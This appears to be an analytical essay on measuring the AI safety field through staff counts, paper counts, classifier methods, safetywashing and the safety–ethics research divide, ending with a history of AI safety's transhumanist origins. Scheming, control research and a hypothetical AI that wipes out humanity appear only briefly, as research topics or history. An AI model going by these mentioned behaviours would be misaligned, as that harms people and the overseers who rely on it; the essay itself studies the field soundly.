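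The 4.5% figure is irrelevant to critics who also object to safety staff at labs. The reply to them is that somebody has to do safety work where the models are. Employees can examine a system before its release and argue for changes while they are still easy to make. Outsiders see only what the company lets them see. According to Ottenheimer, METR worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected on its first two visits to the company, and got the full set only on the third. He meant this as a criticism of METR, but it also shows why it helps to have conscientious people inside the company.

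Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. If so, a safety researcher at a lab may do good work and still be unable to slow a release. But underinvestment could also make each extra researcher more valuable, since the most important problems would still need people to work on them. A fellow who takes a job that the lab would otherwise have given to someone equally good adds little there and might do more at METR. The case for joining is much stronger if the lab would have left the post empty. Destination figures like the 4.5% don't show which case applies.

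### Hiring as evidence of belief

A person's job is weak evidence of their beliefs, because people also take jobs for the salary, the city or the colleagues. Job searches can have other causes too. For example, 80,000 Hours saw more people looking for posts in Washington in February 2025, when the Trump administration began identifying federal jobs to cut.

Choices that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of people's views. METR's president, Chris Painter, said METR's pay was close to that of AI companies but didn't include shares. Someone who turns down valuable equity to work there probably cares about independent evaluation, or at least distrusts the companies. But Painter also expects clear regulation to persuade more company employees to join. If he is right, METR could grow quickly after a new law even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger of AI.

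Counts of job advertisements reflect the views of employers, and sometimes those of the people doing the counting. Demand for policy skills on the 80,000 Hours job board rose after mid-2023, around the time the organisation moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or 80,000 Hours may have looked harder for such jobs once it thought they mattered more.

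## Counting papers

Paper counts are easier to check than headcounts. Each paper has a date, named authors and a public abstract, so a sceptical reader can judge whether it belongs on the list. Paper counts also include work by university researchers, whom McAleese's lists of organisations mostly leave out. But the totals depend even more than headcounts on how safety is defined, and recent ones range from about 2,200 papers to about 56,000.

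### Keywords, citations and classifiers

The simplest method is to search databases for keywords. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic wrote queries for 11 areas, from fairness to reward hacking, and adjusted them until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This check doesn't detect relevant papers that the queries missed. They found strong growth since 2015, though many of the papers they counted were probably ordinary applied machine learning. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems", an older AI technique, appeared as a keyword 929 times.

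Keywords also have more than one meaning. "Alignment" can refer to matching up two images, as Silva points out, and "bias" can be a statistical term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh threw out 86% of their candidate papers.

Another method groups papers by their citations rather than their words. Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other, so software can sort them into clusters. CSET built a Map of Science this way and searched it for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Clusters can group papers that use different vocabulary. But someone still has to decide which clusters count as safety, and a new topic won't have a cluster until enough papers cite each other.

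The third method is to train a classifier. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data service, used this method. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO used the sample to test simple rules, many based on keywords. It kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. ETO used those rules to label a training set, trained the classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. For newer counts, such as Silva's, researchers give a language model a written definition instead of training a classifier.

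Classifiers have trouble with rare categories. Suppose that a share $p$ of papers are really about safety, and that the classifier catches a fraction $c$ of them but also flags a fraction $f$ of all the others. The measured share is then

$$q = cp + f(1-p).$$

With $p$ = 2%, $c$ = 90% and $f$ = 1%, the measured share is 2.8%, and over a third of the flagged papers are not about safety. A 1% error rate produces this many false positives because there are 49 other papers for every safety paper.

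### Why the shares differ

According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

The share of AI safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a 2026 count. For the count, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety.

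Oddly, the broader definition produces the lower share. ETO defines safety research as anything that helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects, including robustness to noisy data, explainability, bias and some work on how people interact with computers. The three-conference count includes only work on highly capable systems and misalignment, and puts explainability, reliability and fairness in other categories. But ETO leaves out some kinds of writing that the AI safety community produces a good deal of: research agendas, most work on public policy, and papers about indirect effects, such as AI gradually destabilising governments.

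Much of the difference comes from the years covered. ETO's figures stop in 2023, just before safety research began to grow quickly at the conferences. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or 0.9%, were about safety under the narrow definition. That is about half of ETO's share for roughly the same period.

It would probably give an even lower figure if it covered the same publications as ETO, because safety research seems to be concentrated at the leading conferences, while ETO's database covers AI articles of every kind, including a great many on medical applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which covers safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. These made up about 8% of the papers at each of four general AI conferences in 2025.

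| Source | What counts | Where | Years | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety, very broadly defined | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Three-conference count | Safety of highly capable systems | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Safety of highly capable systems | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI | Six conferences | 2025 | 1,521 | about 8% at the general ones |

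Counts also depend on which institutions are included. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of 9,439 (12%) as safety and reliability research.

Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI's 8% share has been flat since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold rise in safety's share. Safety may have displaced other responsible AI topics, but Stanford HAI's keyword search probably misses many papers. Silva classified 6.4% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025 as safety and another 4.2% as ethics. The total, 10.6%, is already above 8% without most explainability research, which Stanford HAI includes. The search may miss papers because recent work on language models uses words that weren't common when safety researchers mostly studied image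 classifiers.

ETO has since moved its figures forward a year, to 2019–2024. It now lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says these are 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, of which a little under 3% would be about safety.

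Counts from different ETO editions can't reliably be joined into one series. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, of which 40%, or about 12,000, had American authors. The next edition implies 13,500 American articles and the latest has 11,829, although American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between editions, so the apparent fall probably comes from the database. Growth rates within one edition are more reliable. Over 2017–2022 safety articles grew by 315%, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share could therefore have doubled at most, a far slower rise than the later one at the conferences.

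### Where the growth came from

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers at the three conferences rose 111-fold, from 9 to 999. Part of that is just the growth of machine learning. The number of safety papers $S$ equals the number of accepted papers $A$ times safety's share $s$, so

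$$\frac{S_{2026}}{S_{2019}} = \frac{A_{2026}}{A_{2019}} \times \frac{s_{2026}}{s_{2019}} \approx 4.4 \times 25 \approx 111.$$

The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, and the share about safety grew 25-fold. If that share had not changed, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not take place in 2014. Acceptance rates at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS stayed between 20% and 30%, so looser reviewing does not explain the growth.

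The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML. Between 2019 and 2025, which are both complete years, the number of safety papers grew 83-fold, as accepted papers increased 4.5-fold and safety's share of them increased 18-fold. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS should barely change the 2026 share of 8.3%. If NeurIPS 2026 has as many papers as NeurIPS 2025, which Silva puts at 5,286, and the same 8.3% are on safety, it will add about 440 safety papers.

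These multiples are sensitive to small changes in the 2019 count, which was only nine papers. Two more safety papers that year would have cut the growth from 111-fold to 91-fold, and two fewer would have raised it to 143-fold. The recent rise is better established. Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, when the conferences began to include many papers written after the release of ChatGPT.

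Silva found almost the same curve at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly identical categories. As a check, Silva had Gemma, a model from another family, repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time. In 18 of 30 disagreements, a human reviewer judged Gemma right, always because DeepSeek had kept a paper that didn't belong. Silva's second, stricter pass is meant to remove such papers, but the three-conference count may include some.

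### What the papers are about

The largest topic in the three-conference count until 2022 was adversarial robustness, which is about inputs designed to fool a model, such as subtly altered images. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period there were 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

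Silva reports the opposite trend for interpretability, a fall from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. This is probably because Silva leaves out attacks on narrow image models but accepts interpretability work even on toy models, so interpretability dominates the early years. The 2020 figure is also based on only 34 safety papers. Interpretability is still the largest single topic over the whole period in each count.

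Percentages can also mislead when the total number of papers grows quickly. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 18% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of papers on it rose slightly, from six to about eight.

Few conference papers deal directly with the catastrophes that worry the AI safety community. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers and 101 of the 2,328 in the three-conference count. Silva finds this surprising in a field that makes its public case by appealing to catastrophic risk. Many interpretability researchers would reply that they want to look inside models so that they can catch one that is scheming. It isn't possible to tell from titles and abstracts how many of the 657 interpretability papers have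 that purpose.

### Who writes them

For the three-conference count, software also searched the papers' full texts for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers named one of these groups as an author's affiliation or a source of support. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with an available text did so, or 16%.

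Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the share also fell relative to all the earlier years combined. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers searched had such a tie. Without the 2026 papers, the figure is about 450 out of 1,350, or a third. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A bigger worry is that the list of organisations may omit newer ones, which would exaggerate the fall.

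The organisations' output grew from five papers a year to 150, while papers with no known tie to the community grew from four to 804. MATS led 48 papers over the whole period and Google DeepMind led 42, though DeepMind had at least one author on 107. Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in ten. The community's own research therefore depends heavily on one foundation, though most safety research at these conferences apparently doesn't depend on the community.

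Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose 15-fold, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. The number of papers also suggests how many people his lists leave out. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) found an average of 3.55 authors per paper. At that rate the 804 papers would have about 2,850 author credits. If each person had two, that would still be about 1,400 people, more than McAleese's total for the whole field. Many of them presumably spend most of their time on other subjects, so the number of full-time equivalents would be lower.

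A large share of these researchers are probably Chinese. By ETO's broad definition, 12% of safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had authors at Chinese institutions, and their output grew by 365%. Stanford HAI attributes 812 of the 1,521 responsible AI papers in 2025 to China and 394 to the United States. The year before, it attributed 322 to China and 788 to the United States. American output is unlikely to have halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, so some of the reversal may come from how the papers were matched to countries. Even so, China's part in the research is far larger than McAleese's lists suggest.

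The community's arguments may have persuaded some of these outsiders, which would be a success for field-building. But others may work on safety for commercial reasons, since a company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and refuse to help with crimes whether or not its staff worry about extinction. The growth in papers is therefore good evidence that safety has become a normal research topic, but poor evidence that the community's beliefs have spread as fast.

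### Is capability research relabelled as safety?

Some of the growth could come from researchers attaching a fashionable label to work they would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism comes from inside the community.

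They tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, scaled so that every test counted equally. They then found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most, and gave model $i$ the capability score

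$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations with capability of 79% and 62%. Ordinary capability tests correlate with each other at about 68% on average. A company could therefore expect to do better on these "alignment" tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and recommend that anyone who publishes a new benchmark report its correlation with capability.

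This shows that relabelling would be easy, but not how often it happens. Even if benchmark scores rise with general ability, a particular paper can still make a model safer without making it more capable. Both tests also measure how good people find a chatbot's answers, which is weak evidence of whether the chatbot would deceive them.

Alignment training is probably the category in the three-conference count most open to the charge of relabelling, since a model that does what users want is also a better product. Even if all 457 of its papers had appeared in 2026 and none deserved the label, 542 safety papers would remain that year. That is 4.5% of all papers, about 14 times the share in 2019. Relabelling within alignment training therefore can't explain most of the rise, though it may well happen in other categories.

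Authors can easily fool a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts by adding a sentence about the risks of advanced AI. Silva tried to deal with this in the second pass, which dropped papers where safety was only a side note and cut the total from 3,172 to 2,182. The number of remaining papers grew just as steeply. But the second pass was the least reliable step. Gemma and DeepSeek agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pass also wouldn't catch an author who had rewritten the whole abstract around safety.

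Honest disagreement about what counts as safety probably matters more than opportunism. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety and found that only 27% met a narrower definition. Another 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The difference arose because the two studies used different definitions of safety, not because anyone had relabelled the papers.

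### Forum posts and unpublished work

Much of the community's research never goes through peer review, and some of it doesn't appear in databases of articles at all. Juric and colleagues complained in 2020 that many interesting ideas appeared only in blog posts and their comments, where they were hard to find and easy to reinvent. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. Companies keep some of their work private too, and Semafor, reporting on ETO's first count, added that they would say safety is built into their ordinary work.

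Counts of conference papers are likely to understate the research closest to the community's main worries. Control is an established research area with its own mentors and jobs, but it has only nine papers in the three-conference count. Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, have five. People who work on such topics can post their results the same week and get comments from the colleagues whose opinion they care about most, so they have less reason to wait months for a conference. Some of the gap that surprised Silva may come from looking only at conferences.

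In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues made an early attempt to map the alignment literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the five clusters they found. One covered agents, meaning systems that act in a real or simulated world. Another covered tools such as classifiers and included language models. This grouping made sense when language models mostly produced text on request. Now that they browse the web and run code, the same research would belong in the agent cluster, and repeating the survey with the 2022 categories would produce a misleading trend.

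*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers much more of the informal literature. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every AI Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. According to the project's *Methodology*, the basic unit is the research agenda, which can span many papers and several organisations. The same person or piece of work can also appear under more than one agenda. The review is useful for finding out what people are working on, but adding up its entries would count some work twice.

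## The divide between safety and ethics researchers

Counts like Silva's list AI ethics separately from AI safety, and many people in both fields would too. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said in a Texas talk that a few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant much the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but less than one might wish.

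Safety researchers mostly worry about severe harm from very capable future systems, including human extinction. Ethics researchers mostly study harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. The two groups also tend to explain failures differently. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher might conclude that its designers gave it the wrong objective, and look for a better one. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask why past hiring favoured men, who decided to automate hiring, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

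The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who worked on present harms attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks when the industry was already hurting people.

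Ethics researchers often say that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Safety researchers, and engineers in general, often say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to guide changes to a model. This criticism applies to some ethics research much more than the rest, since ethics researchers have also produced fairness metrics and methods for auditing algorithms. And some remedies, such as a legal right to appeal against an automated decision, don't require any change to the model.

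### The distraction argument

The distraction argument assumes that attention and money for AI's problems come from a roughly fixed pool, and that the risk of extinction is too remote to deserve much of either.

Häggström questions whether the pool of attention is fixed. Warnings about extinction might make people take all of AI's effects more seriously, and some of the extra attention could go to bias or privacy. He cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letter. But the letter came soon after the release of GPT-4, which also drew attention to AI, so the letter may not have caused the increase.

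Experiments avoid that problem. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how people respond to different accounts of AI's dangers. According to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation programme, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

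This is good evidence about the public, but the ethics researchers' complaint is largely about funders and governments. Readers can worry about two problems at once, but a parliamentary committee may not have time to draft bills on both. It is harder to judge whether funding for AI safety takes money away from ethics research. A donor who gives to AI safety because of longtermism might never have paid for research on biased hiring, in which case ethics researchers lose nothing. But a university with one post to fill has to choose between the two fields.

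The assumption that extinction is remote probably matters more. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, spending on that risk is wasteful even when it takes nothing from ethics research. Otherwise, present harms might still deserve more money, but nobody could reasonably call existential risk a distraction. Bristow and colleagues likewise suggest that disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI underlies many of the other disputes, including those over urgency and regulation.

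Häggström found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected both sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. He says his own sympathies lie with safety, and the imbalance has an innocent explanation, since people who think they are losing an audience have more reason to complain. Safety advocates have also been dismissive, for instance by calling ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues".

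### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences covered AI, machine learning or language in general, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. Searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords left 11,831 papers. Because the keywords caught many irrelevant papers, they had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash check the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442.

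They then scored each paper by its keywords. With $k_S$ safety keywords and $k_E$ ethics keywords, its score is

$$\frac{k_S}{k_S + k_E}.$$

Roytburg and Miller classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). They also scored each author on all of that author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 of the 20,690, and linked any two of the remaining authors who had written a paper together.

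The main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people of the same group. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl work on safety, and Dina and Eve on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with each other, Dina has written with Eve, and Carl has written with Dina. Four of these five ties join people of the same group, so homophily is 80%. For safety alone it is 75%, because three of the four ties that involve a safety researcher are within safety. For ethics it is 50%, because one of the two ties that involve an ethics researcher is within ethics.

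The overall figure is higher than both group figures because the tie between Carl and Dina counts against each group separately but only once in the total. The real results have the same odd look. Homophily is 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If $s$, $e$ and $x$ are the numbers of ties within safety, within ethics and across the divide, then

$$\frac{s}{s+x}=0.735,\qquad \frac{e}{e+x}=0.682,\qquad \frac{s+e}{s+e+x}=0.831.$$

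The first two equations give about 2.8 safety ties and 2.1 ethics ties for every tie between the two groups, which confirms that 83% of ties (4.9 of 5.9) are within a group. The group figures make both sides look more open than they are, because they count a tie within a group once even though it gives two researchers a colleague from their own side. If each tie is counted once for each researcher it connects, about 85% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and about 81% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers.

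### What the null models rule out

Some homophily would exist even if nobody cared about the divide. With two groups of these sizes, random ties would stay within a group about 51% of the time. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against two null models, which are artificial networks that keep some features of the real one and randomise the rest. The first keeps every tie but assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random. The second keeps each author's number of ties but randomises whom each author is tied to. Both models matched the real network's homophily in at most a tiny fraction of 1,000 attempts, so luck, the sizes of the groups and a few very prolific authors can't explain the result.

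Part of this gap might come from how authors are labelled, though. Writing a safety paper together moves both authors towards the safety label. Suppose researchers ignore the divide, half of all papers are on safety, and each author has three papers and is labelled by the majority. Two people who share one safety paper each need just one more among their other two, and each has a 75% chance of getting it. Their labels match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though neither preferred their own side. Both null models remove this effect, so neither can be used to measure how much it contributes. A better test would shuffle the topics of the papers and then relabel the authors. The real figure is well above 62.5%, so a gap would probably remain, but a smaller one than 83.1% suggests.

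Of the authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) are mixed, compared with 9% of those with only one. Part of the difference arises because a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and people who write more papers use more words. "Transparency" and "copyright" are ethics keywords, while "testing" and "explainability" are safety keywords. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of the established researchers work on both subjects.

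Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% figure is hard to interpret. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because any score the paper received would make at least one of them mixed. Every tie across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller placed on one side, and they don't explain how they chose the side. They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions.

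It is also unclear how much of the gap concerns extinction. When Silva rechecked the papers Roytburg and Miller classed as safety research, only about a quarter met a definition centred on highly capable systems. Some of the homophily may simply reflect the separation between disciplines, since 1,349 of the 6,442 papers came from the two specialist ethics conferences, which attract lawyers and social scientists who rarely write for machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller do not compare their result with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, so 83.1% homophily could be normal for specialists.

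### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 5% of authors with the most ties, about 228 people, appear on 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties scrambled |
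|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the labels are shuffled, 86.4% of the chains still pass through the top 5%. Well-connected people link almost any two groups in a co-authorship network, so this result has little to do with safety and ethics in particular. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 safety papers by social science PhD students, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held even the safety network together.

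When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8%, and when they removed the top 400, it reached 90.7%. Prolific authors seem to provide more than their share of the ties across the divide. But the labelling effect would produce a similar rise, because it is strongest for people with few papers, who make up more of the network once the prolific authors are removed. Removing 100 authors also cut the share of chains through the top 1% to zero. The same happened in both null models, probably because the top 1% is only about 46 people and they were among those removed.

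The divide looks smaller when measured by the distance between researchers. Chains of up to five ties connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were shuffled. They connect 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five ties of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

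### Is the gap widening?

Roytburg and Miller call the schism "growing", but their data can't show this because they combine all six years into one network and give no homophily figure for individual years. Their yearly totals, which rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, show only that the two fields combined grew.

The best evidence about change points the other way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. Software turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two such lists $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

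$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Average similarity between the fields rose over the years, mostly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Their choice of papers could also have affected their results. The safety collection starts with the 383 papers from their earlier review, whose search ended in November 2023. Later papers come from a hand-picked list of organisations and authors, including policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose work probably reads more like ethics research than a paper on noisy data does. Even if the two fields' subjects are converging, their researchers may still not be working together.

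Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold somebody accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

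### Two camps or many?

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) traces the conflict to different ideas of knowledge. Many safety researchers judge a system by what it does, so they test it and compare scores. Many ethics researchers think a system's behaviour has meaning only in a social setting, so they learn little from laboratory scores. This could explain why researchers from the two groups don't write papers together even when they work on the same topic, since co-authors have to agree on what counts as evidence. Johnson also accepts that the borders between the groups are fluid.

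Bristow and colleagues go further and argue that the two camps are stereotypes. People also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Members of both supposed camps distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same regulations.

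Safety research is broad enough to include topics that many would call ethics, such as trust and accountability. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together in the 383 papers they reviewed. Those two topics fell in the largest of the four clusters, which was about people, health and society. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction.

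*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This is some evidence for two camps, but the division is different from the one between ethics and safety, because an engineer can see AI as a controllable tool and have no interest in bias. Despite their differences, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

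## How AI safety grew out of transhumanism

Some of the distrust between the two fields concerns AI safety's origins. Its best-known founders were transhumanists, and in 2000 the most influential of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible. By 2016 the field's most prominent paper dealt with engineering problems such as reward hacking. Critics suspect that the founders changed their public message more than their aims.

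Checking that suspicion requires separating people's hope for a transhuman future from their wish to hasten it and from the language they use in public. People can give up one of these and keep the others. For example, someone might hope for minds far greater than ours but want to wait a century for them, while someone else might want them very soon but avoid the subject with journalists.

### A race against nanotechnology

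The Extropian movement formed around the transhumanist Max More in the 1980s. Its name plays on entropy, the tendency towards decay, which Extropians thought living beings could defy. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) describes them as libertarians, often hostile to government, who wanted to speed up the development of new technology. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), their online community included Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, as well as people who later helped to start cryptocurrency.

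Yudkowsky called himself a Singularitarian, meaning someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence to be created and works to make it happen. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create it as fast as possible. He wanted speed partly because about 150,000 people died every day, and he hoped his four grandparents would live long enough to benefit. He also thought that somebody would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Even creating one that was certain to kill everyone "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", he wrote, because he would rather die in the creation of something better than die of old age.

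The superweapon he had in mind was nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of several autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky recalls an argument in 1997 or 1998 with other enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against. He disagreed, and realised for the first time that intelligent life could die out. He had already planned to build AI quickly, and now he also wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

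Yudkowsky announced a detailed programme on the Extropians' mailing list on 1 January 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed creating a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. His target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He hoped politicians would not interfere, and wanted supporters to be ready to fight or evade any regulation of AI. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or China. He thought it might make sense to tone down the message in introductory material to avoid frightening people, but saw no point in doing so on the more advanced websites.

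That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines site's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People also continued to discuss transhumanism, superintelligence and existential risk on SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly.

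### Yudkowsky changes his mind

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described design features meant to produce a "friendly", or benevolent, machine and analysed how its psychology might differ from ours. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical even without such features, and in April 2001 he still considered this "probably true". He saw safety work as a precaution and still wanted superintelligence to be built quickly.

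According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forced certain outcomes to happen without thinking at all. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and concluded that all three were "optimisation processes", which push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this kind would choose the action

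$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability it assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and the utility function $U$ gives each outcome a score. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search for good actions. It doesn't make $U$ any kinder. Yudkowsky looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

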